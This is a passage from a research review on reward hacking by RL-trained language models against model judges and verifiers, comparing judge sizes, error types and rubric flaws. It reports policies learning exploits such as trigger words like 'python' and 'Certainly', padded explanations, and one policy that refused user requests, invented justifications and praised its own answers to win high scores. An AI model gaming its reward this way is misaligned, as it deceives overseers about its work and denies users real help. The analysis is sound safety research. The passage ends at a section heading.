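*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some newer support. Its experiments trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini, which scored their answers on a list of criteria. As training continued, a panel of stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. This share grew at a similar rate for all three policies.

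### Judges larger than the policy in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the sizes of both the policy and the judge, using newer models. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and wrote short stories, which judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters compared two at a time. The policies were trained with online DPO (direct preference optimization). In this method, the policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes the policy more likely to produce that story and less likely to produce the other.

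The gold reward came from a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues trained the judges on this model's verdicts, then used it to compare stories from different stages of each run. They converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

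The experiments used two kinds of trained judge. Answer-Only judges gave an immediate verdict, and Thinking judges reasoned first. For a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with an Answer-Only judge, the highest gold rating was 1,488 with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The gap between the first and last of these ratings corresponds to the policy trained with the largest judge winning about 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the smallest. Thinking judges also benefited from size, but less steadily, with the highest rating being 1,507 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

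So judges continued to improve with size even after they were larger than the policy. Across all 16 combinations, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for Answer-Only judges and 116 for Thinking judges, measured on the average of each run's five best snapshots. These figures summarize a sparse set of single runs and are not a law for predicting new ones.

Size did not eliminate overoptimization within the range tested. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Based on the gold ratings, the step-460 policy would be expected to win only about 15% of comparisons with its step-320 version.

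Policy size mattered more here than in the OpenAI experiment, at least with Thinking judges. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. The two policies smaller than the judge peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded run. We would expect this if exploitation takes longer when the judge is more capable than the policy.

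But the pattern did not appear with Answer-Only judges, where the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. Raychev and colleagues also measured progress in steps, while Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A larger policy might have moved further with each step. The newer study's KL records were too incomplete to check this, and Raychev and colleagues set aside their earlier attempts to fit curves to them, so they provide no estimate of b.

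### The more accurate judge was often the worse teacher

When tested on fixed pairs of stories, Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges at every size. In training, however, Answer-Only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average advantage over all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about two in three. Even among Thinking judges, the most accurate was not the best to train with. A 4-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy after 250 steps of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

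This conflicts with the earlier comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter judges, in which the judges that reasoned led to higher gold rewards. The two kinds of judge in the newer study also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold model was itself an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family as the judges, and it may have shared some of the Answer-Only judges' preferences. Raychev and colleagues had another Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the story from the policy trained by an Answer-Only judge in 42 of them, close to an even split.

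The stories are another reason to doubt the gold ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an Answer-Only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. A human reader would soon tire of this, but a model that compares one pair of stories at a time can't detect that thousands of others open the same way. The policy may have exploited a weakness shared by the judge and the gold model, in which case the rating would keep rising while the collection of stories got worse.

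The length of the runs matters too. When Raychev and colleagues, using an Answer-Only judge, made the training penalty for moving away from the starting policy 50 times weaker, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. More optimization was still improving measured quality, so these runs probably ended before overoptimization became serious. That fits Claim B for this budget, if we trust the gold model.

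### How much a judge can learn from comparisons

A judge's training data may limit it even when the judge is large. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias consider a simplified world in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The judge learns about quality only from M comparisons. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most

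σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt.

The formula combines a limit from the KL budget with a limit from the data. The best of n draws from a bell curve is about σ × √(2 ln n) above the average, and selecting it takes about ln n nats, so a KL budget of K allows a gain of roughly σ × √(2K). M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the judge can't tell the remaining responses apart. However hard the policy optimizes, on average it can't do better than picking the best response that appeared in the comparisons and suits the prompt.

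The limit on the gain rises very slowly with more data. If p = 1, the limit is 4.2σ with 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Optimizing past a KL divergence of 8.7 nats in the first case, or 13.3 nats in the second, can't raise the limit and may do harm.

This holds for any judge built from the comparisons, however cleverly, but the theory assumes that the judge starts with no information about quality. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of text before its first comparison, and a prompted judge may need no comparisons at all. The theory leaves out this prior knowledge, which is one of the main advantages of a stronger judge, so the result doesn't count against stronger judges in general. The theory also limits how much can be gained but doesn't describe how fast the gold reward falls, so it has no coefficient that corresponds to b.

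Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of training data on three judges, the largest with 4 billion parameters. For each judge, they drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter policy and found the number of responses, n, that gave the highest gold reward. As they increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest judge, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, but ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57%.

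The diminishing returns are therefore well supported, at least for these judges. The experiment is less informative about a large capability gap because no judge was larger than the policy. The researchers also never trained a policy. They only selected and reweighted existing responses, so nothing in the experiment could make a rare exploit more common over time.

### Larger judges for image generators

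The largest judges in this line of work score images and videos. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Yu Gao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each judge is given a new image and a reference image made from the same prompt, and is asked whether the new one is better. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes".

Human evaluators then checked whether the trained generator's images matched the prompts. This avoids the problem of a gold model that shares the judge's flaws.

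| Judge size (parameters) | Accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training data | Accuracy on pairs from other datasets | Human score for Seedream-3.0 | Human score for FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
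| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Training with larger judges led to better images from both generators, apart from a tiny dip for FLUX.1-dev with the 4-billion-parameter judge. A judge's accuracy on data similar to its training data did not reliably predict image quality. The 4-billion-parameter judge was less accurate on such data than the 2-billion-parameter one but led to a much better Seedream. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on unfamiliar data is the better predictor, which makes sense if optimization moves the generator's outputs away from the judge's training data.

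The training method makes this result more impressive. Like Kwa and colleagues' search for overrated text, it uses the judge's own gradients, which show how to change an image to raise its score. The generator could therefore search for the judge's flaws much more directly than a language-model policy can, yet people still preferred the images produced with larger judges.

Wu and colleagues go further and say that their large judges are resistant to reward hacking. They cite the rewards late in training, which still varied widely with the 26-billion-parameter judge but had settled into a narrow range with the smallest judges. They interpret a narrow range as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto a few high-scoring kinds of image.

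That is possible, but varied rewards don't prove that a judge is hard to exploit, since a judge with noisy scores would also give varied rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that policies learn more slowly from rewards that vary little, so a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy within a given budget. Even the true reward can be less effective than a proxy for this reason. The larger image judges may have helped partly by giving rewards that were easier to learn from, whether or not they had fewer exploits. The table also gives only one human score for each trained generator, so we can't tell whether quality had already peaked, and Wu and colleagues fit no curve from which to estimate b.

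The benefit also depended on the generator's size. When the judge grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, Seedream-3.0 gained 3.2 points, while a version with about a fifth as many parameters gained 1.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need correspondingly larger judges to reach their full potential.

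## Experiments with judges of different strength on problems with known answers

Most of the scaling studies used another model as the gold reward, and that model may have shared the judge's flaws. Wang avoided this by using problems with known answers to test judges up to 16 times the size of the policy.

### Separating the judge from the gap

A policy may exploit one judge faster than another because that judge has a smaller lead over the policy, or because that judge is worse regardless of the policy. Claim B is about the lead. Training one policy against several judges can't separate the two explanations, because a better judge also has a larger lead over that policy.

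Wang therefore paired each of several judges with two policies, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters from the first section. Before reinforcement learning, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. Using two policies allows cases where the explanations predict opposite results. Suppose a mediocre judge paired with the weaker policy has a larger lead over its policy than a good judge paired with the stronger one. The mediocre judge should resist exploitation longer if the size of the lead determines how long a judge lasts, but the good judge should if the judge's own quality does.

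The study covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the policy. Wang measured the lead as

capability gap = ln(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

where AUC describes the judge and accuracy is the share of test problems the policy solved before training. For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and the smaller policy, this is 1.69 + 0.71, or 2.40.

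The measure of exploitation starts from the judge's false-positive rate (FPR):

fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) ÷ (1 − starting FPR)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more of the wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The "plateau" is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

### Judges 15 times larger than the policy

These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

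| Judge | Size relative to policy | AUC at start | FPR at start | FPR, steps 101–150 | Plateau | Policy's test accuracy at step 150 (33% at start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.1 | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.6 | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
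| OLMo-2-1B | 3.0 | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14.9 | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

The policy fooled all three of the judges that were about 15 or 16 times its size, but how often it did so depended on the judge's model family. Late in training, the Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the OLMo judge accepted nearly 90%. Within each family, the share of wrong answers accepted levelled off at a lower rate for the larger judge, although the Llama and OLMo judges of different sizes also came from different releases.

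None of the 12 combinations raised average test accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage, but the judges' acceptance rates still rose. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for instance, went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's test answers to accepting 91%, while accuracy fell. With the best judge, accuracy stayed at 33%.

To find out what a perfect judge would have achieved, Wang repeated the recipe with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, a real improvement that it had missed when trained on judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Its flat accuracy under the best judge may therefore be due to the short recipe rather than the judge.

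The exploits were ordinary mistakes. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers that the answer-reading program had marked wrong and found no gibberish or magic phrases. The first error was a faulty plan for solving the problem in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54 (such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 from the first section), and a misread quantity in 28.

The policy already wrote such answers before training. On one problem about city populations, two samples from the untrained small policy were both wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one with a score of 0.32. By step 22, the policy had written a new wrong answer to the same problem, containing the line "3 * 2000 - 500 = 550", and the judge scored that answer 0.68.

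### Larger gaps, earlier exploitation

Wang chose two comparisons before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge that appears in both. In each comparison, the combination with the larger capability gap comes first.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Capability gap | Step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
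| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over the policy was fooled sooner and more thoroughly. We would expect the opposite if a larger lead made a judge harder to fool. A developer choosing between these set-ups would have done better to compare the judges' accuracy than their leads.

The difference in pace may also have arisen because the larger policy solved about half of its training problems early on, while the smaller one solved less than a quarter. Lyu and colleagues found with easy and hard problems that exploits spread less when correct solutions compete with them for reward. A stronger policy might therefore be slower to exploit any judge, but comparisons with the same judge are mixed. The larger policy took longer than the smaller one to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 with the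 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge (step 23 versus step 17), but about as long with the 7-billion-parameter one (step 45 versus step 49).

Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A value of −1 would mean that better judges always had lower plateaus. The correlation between the capability gap and the plateau was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the study was too small to show that the two correlations really differ, so Wang doesn't claim to have separated the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the combinations as independent even though many share a judge or a policy.

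The study is a preprint on a single task. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript. Wang designed each stage, checked the results and takes responsibility for them. Each stage had a written plan, locked before its runs, and the paper lists where the work departed from those plans.

### Random errors and systematic errors

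Every judge's false-positive rate in Wang's table rose during training, which means that the judges made systematic errors, ones that depend on something in the question or the answer, such as a keyword or a confident tone. A policy may learn to trigger such errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, if a judge tossed a coin over every wrong answer, its false-positive rate would stay at 50% whatever the policy wrote, so the policy could not learn to exploit it.

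Random errors are much less dangerous. *Rate or Fate?*, whose equation for the share of bad outputs came up earlier, puts the threshold between learning and collapse at zero for the quantity

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of correct answers is J ÷ σ higher than that of wrong ones. If J is positive, training makes wrong answers rarer, though more slowly when J is small. If J is zero, training doesn't improve the policy, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. A judge that accepted a random 80% of correct answers and a random 50% of wrong ones could still be used to improve the policy.

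All of Wang's judges started well above that threshold, with the lowest J at about 0.25. If their errors had been random, every policy should have improved, however slowly. Instead, several policies lost most of their accuracy. J at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of whether a policy will improve when the judge's errors are systematic.

### How much random error training can absorb

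Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a policy with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. ("Verifier" is this literature's word for whatever supplies the reward, whether a program or a model.) With probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of solutions to one problem. Inverting a group turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

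(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At a noise rate of p = 20%, the training signal is 60% of its normal strength and still points in the right direction. Late in training, the average score was within one point of the noise-free level of 0.890 at every noise rate tested up to 20%, although the 95% interval at 20% extends to a loss of nearly three points. The average was about two points below the noise-free level at 30%, and it dropped substantially at 40% and above.

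The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit individual solutions or whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues inverted results at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 if they inverted individual solutions and 0.891 if they inverted whole groups. An error in one solution changes its rank within the group, and the update depends on that ranking.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They also list cases where random errors did more than slow learning. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on competition mathematics only from 76% to 72%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, a rate at which J is still 0.4.

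### The same flaw with different policies

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. This let them compare random and systematic errors on the same task. The table gives each policy's accuracy after training.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
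| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by a few points, while accepting every answer that contained the word "python" destroyed both policies. They learned to write Python-like code, which was never run, and then put an arbitrary number in the answer box. When the accepted word was "Certainly", they added it to working that was mostly sound. Nearly everything they wrote then earned full reward, so they stopped improving. The pattern was the same in three repeats of the main experiments and with a 32-billion-parameter policy.

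Other runs support the argument behind Claim B, that a flaw matters only if the policy reaches it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and the flaw that had ruined the other policies did not affect it. How often a phrase appeared at the start of training also mattered. OLMo initially used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its outputs and "let me verify" in 5.9%, both mostly in its worse answers. When the checker accepted anything containing "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions and almost never solved a problem. When the checker accepted anything containing "let me verify", the policy stopped using the phrase and learned nearly as well as with a perfect checker.

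Policies also exploit a trick only if it works often enough. When "python" triggered a false acceptance only half the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower, and the Qwen policy began to collapse before recovering after about step 100. A likely explanation, as in the exposure experiments, is that training discourages a trick that the judge accepts less often than the policy's usual answers. If so, a better judge can keep a policy from exploiting a trick even if the judge still sometimes accepts it, as long as the policy can learn to do the task.

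But a lower false-positive rate did not always help. The rule that accepts near misses covers a range on both sides of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues halved this range and moved it entirely to one side, so the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The policies ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

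Systematic errors can also be harmless when they are specific to particular problems and no general trick triggers them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on code problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. In two of its three sets of runs, the share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat, and in the third it drifted down. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but training did not make such programs more common.

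### Errors in the policy's favour

An answer key can show that a final answer is wrong, but it can't score the explanation behind it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can check which features determine the decision regardless of the others' values.

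The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a complete reason that the explanation covers:

score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Small penalties apply for length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision and the explanation cites exactly those three, it scores 1. If it also cites five irrelevant ones, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 3/8, and the score is 0.55.

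Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the policy for 150 steps using flawed versions of this checker. The exact version also scored every output, but those scores did not affect training. The policy's true score on unfamiliar access rules was 0.731 before training. Where the table has two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
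| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses Claude Haiku to read which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the policy came to cite more features, going from about six to 7.5 in one run and from about five to 8.6 in the other. At the end of the first run, this checker's average score for the test explanations was 0.940, while the true average was 0.667. The recall-only checker led to the same padding, with a score of 0.974 against a true 0.692.

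Other flaws harmed training in different ways. The checker that looked only at the decision gave almost every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences to learn from. Random misreadings were more harmful than in the coding experiments, but they also affected about 80% of explanations, because each of the ten features had a 15% chance of being misread.

To compare the flaws, the researchers measured each checker's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They found that the loss of true score, relative to training on the exact checker, was roughly

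loss = k × selection error × share of steps with any learning signal

with k = 1.81 for optimistic checkers, which overrate explanations on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. At a selection error of 0.15, with a signal at every step, the expected loss is about 0.27 for an optimistic checker and 0.12 for a pessimistic one. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that an optimistic error rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can adopt, while a pessimistic error mostly withholds reward from good behaviour.

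The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In ten further runs with different software and models, the "enough features" checker always reduced the true score, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. Optimistic errors still did more harm per unit of selection error, though the estimate was very uncertain.

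One of these follow-ups bears on whether exploiting a judge takes skill. With Phi-3.5-mini as the policy and a true score of 0.672 before reinforcement learning, the flawed checker did almost no damage (0.017). When the researchers gave the same model more initial training, which raised its starting score to 0.764, the damage grew to 0.087, as they had predicted before the run. This single comparison fits the premise that a weak policy may lack the competence to exploit a flaw.

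### Two runs in which a stronger judge held up

The Claude Haiku result favours Claim B. The judge was presumably much more capable than the 4-billion-parameter policy, which ended up performing as well as policies trained on the exact checker. Early in training the judge was too generous, giving an average score of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit this. But the judge preferred the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time. Overrating everything by a similar amount does little harm, because it doesn't change the ranking within a group.

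Plesner and colleagues report a similar case in code. They replaced the program that runs the tests with a model that read the solution and the tests and predicted which ones would pass. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.487 before training. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, it peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869, compared with 0.900 and 0.884 when the program ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 by step 39 and then declined, although the judge's scores kept rising.

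Each of these results comes from a single run, and both judges had an easier task than Wang's. Claude Haiku only had to identify the features an explanation cited, and a program determined whether they mattered. The 30-billion-parameter judge could see the tests, which may explain why it did so well at less than four times the policy's size when Wang's judges, at 15 times the policy's size, did not.

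### What a frontier judge would change

Wang's results refute a simple version of Claim B, in which a judge 15 times the policy's size is safe. They are much weaker evidence about a frontier model that reasons at length over a small policy's work. Wang's judges had to answer in one word, so they could not work through the sum of 5, 8 and 28 before accepting 31. A judge that first worked out the answer would probably reject most mistakes of this kind. Wang mentions making the judge commit to its own answer as a possible defence but did not test it.

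These judges were also weaker than the ratio of sizes suggests. Even the best one accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training. The policy wrote 64 solutions per step and got about 49 wrong, so the judge rewarded about eight wrong answers in the first step. A judge that accepted one wrong answer in 1,000 would reward about seven in an entire 150-step run, if its error rate stayed constant.

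Whether the rate would stay constant depends on what those seven answers have in common. If they are unrelated mistakes by the judge, training has almost nothing to amplify. If they all open with the same empty phrase, each reward makes the phrase more likely and the rate climbs. A judge that can solve the problem could still be fooled this way, since Qwen2.5-72B already had the correct answers when a much smaller policy learned to get its approval with "Thought Process:". None of these experiments tested policies of different strengths against judges that reason at length, so they don't show which kind of error would remain.

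## Experiments with stronger judges on rubrics and open-ended tasks

Medical advice and essays have no answer key, so the gold measure is usually a stronger model or a panel of models. The policy may exploit this measure along with its judge, so a finding of no exploitation means only that the gold measure detected none. In two studies from 2026, judges that looked safe by the gold measure looked much worse when the researchers examined the outputs another way.

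### A weak and a strong verifier with the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge, or verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and

reward = weight of the credited criteria ÷ total weight

The researchers trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy against a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the rest of the recipe the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the gold measure.

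Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. The other figures in the table describe the verifiers before training.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited criteria, as a share of all verdicts, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
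| Wrongly credited criteria, as a share of all verdicts, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The untrained policy scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

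The panel still rejected roughly one in five of the strong verifier's new credits, but ordinary error would produce about as many rejections. Before training, the policy met about a quarter of the medical criteria, and the strong verifier wrongly credited another 5%, so about 18% of its credits were wrong from the start. The same rough calculation for the weak verifier gives 36%, close to the 39% at its first checkpoint. Only the weak verifier's rate then climbed. By the panel's measure, the strong verifier had exploits that training did not amplify, as Claim B predicts for a judge about 17 times the policy's size.

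The panel's verdicts can also be wrong, so the researchers compared the panel members and both verifiers with medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, a score on which 100 means perfect agreement. The strong verifier scored 80, about the same as the panel members, who scored 79 to 81. The weak verifier scored only slightly lower, at 75 to 76, yet it produced about seven times as many rejected credits during training as the strong verifier.

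### The exploits that remained

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or didn't explain as required. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point or a general mention of the topic instead of the exact claim.

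These proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers and changed little during training. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes less often. All of them are easy to trigger, since an answer only has to touch vaguely on many topics. However, a smaller model sorted GPT-5.4's descriptions into a fixed set of categories, which may make the two verifiers look more alike than they are.

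The weak verifier's own scores kept rising to the end of the run, so they didn't show that quality had peaked. The researchers found a way to detect the peak without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same policy was to produce those answers with the rubric hidden. This gap shrinks as training teaches the policy to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could use it to stop a run early, though this would only limit the damage from a weak verifier.

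### When the rubric is at fault

A judge error occurs when the judge misapplies the rubric. A specification error is a flaw in the rubric that lets a bad answer meet the criteria. A stronger judge can correct only judge errors.

Suppose a patient asks why anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the rubric gives 5 points for explaining that blood plasma increases more than red blood cells do, 3 for listing three symptoms, and 2 for advising the patient to see a doctor. A lenient judge gives the 5 points for any mention of changes in the blood, while a careful judge gives them only for the explanation.

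| Answer | Lenient judge | Careful judge | Careful judge, with a fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains the plasma increase and advises seeing a doctor, but lists no symptoms | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| B: says only that pregnancy changes the blood, lists the symptoms and advises seeing a doctor | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C: meets all three criteria, but adds a false claim that iron tablets harm the baby | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

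The careful judge corrects the lenient judge's error on answer B. But it still gives answer C full marks, which is correct under this rubric. The last column adds a criterion worth 10 points for containing no false medical claims, which puts answer A first. This criterion is harder to check because the judge has to know some medicine instead of looking for particular content, so a better rubric may need a better judge.

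The medical run with the strong verifier seems to have failed in the same way as answer C. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained | Trained with the strong verifier |
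|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy trained on them gains by adding material and loses little if some of it is false. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, and they ran each setup once.

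The strong verifier did less harm than the weak one, even though it applied the flawed rubrics more strictly. Training with the weak verifier lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions, while training with the strong verifier lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. But the strong verifier could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Even the policy that did best against its untrained version, which was trained on science questions with the strong verifier, won only 37.6% of those comparisons.

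The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers told the judges that had no rubric to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which favours the untrained model's style. On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell only slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41, but the policy's HealthBench score rose at the same time, so some of that gain may also come from including more material.

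### Reasoning judges and a misleading success

The rubric study's panel disagreed with itself once the rubric was removed. A gold measure can also fail because the policy has learned to fool it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b as its gold judge, the same model that served as the strong verifier in the rubric study. The gold judge gave scores from 0 to 9 to answers to a wide range of user requests, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately, while others, with 1.7 to 8 billion, reasoned first. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

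The policies exploited every judge that scored immediately, not only the 1.7-billion-parameter one described earlier. With a larger judge, gold reward peaked higher and collapsed later, but even the largest judge did not prevent the collapse, and neither did KL penalties of four different strengths.

From the reward curves alone, the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem and improve the policies. The gold reward rose along with the judges' own scores, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

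The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy declined users' requests, invented a justification and added a favourable assessment of its own answer. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, although its instructions warned about text written to win a high score. The researchers revised those instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

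The higher gold rewards from reasoning judges are therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge safer. The earlier comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter judges is also weak evidence, because it used the same gold judge.

### Why the exploit worked on larger judges

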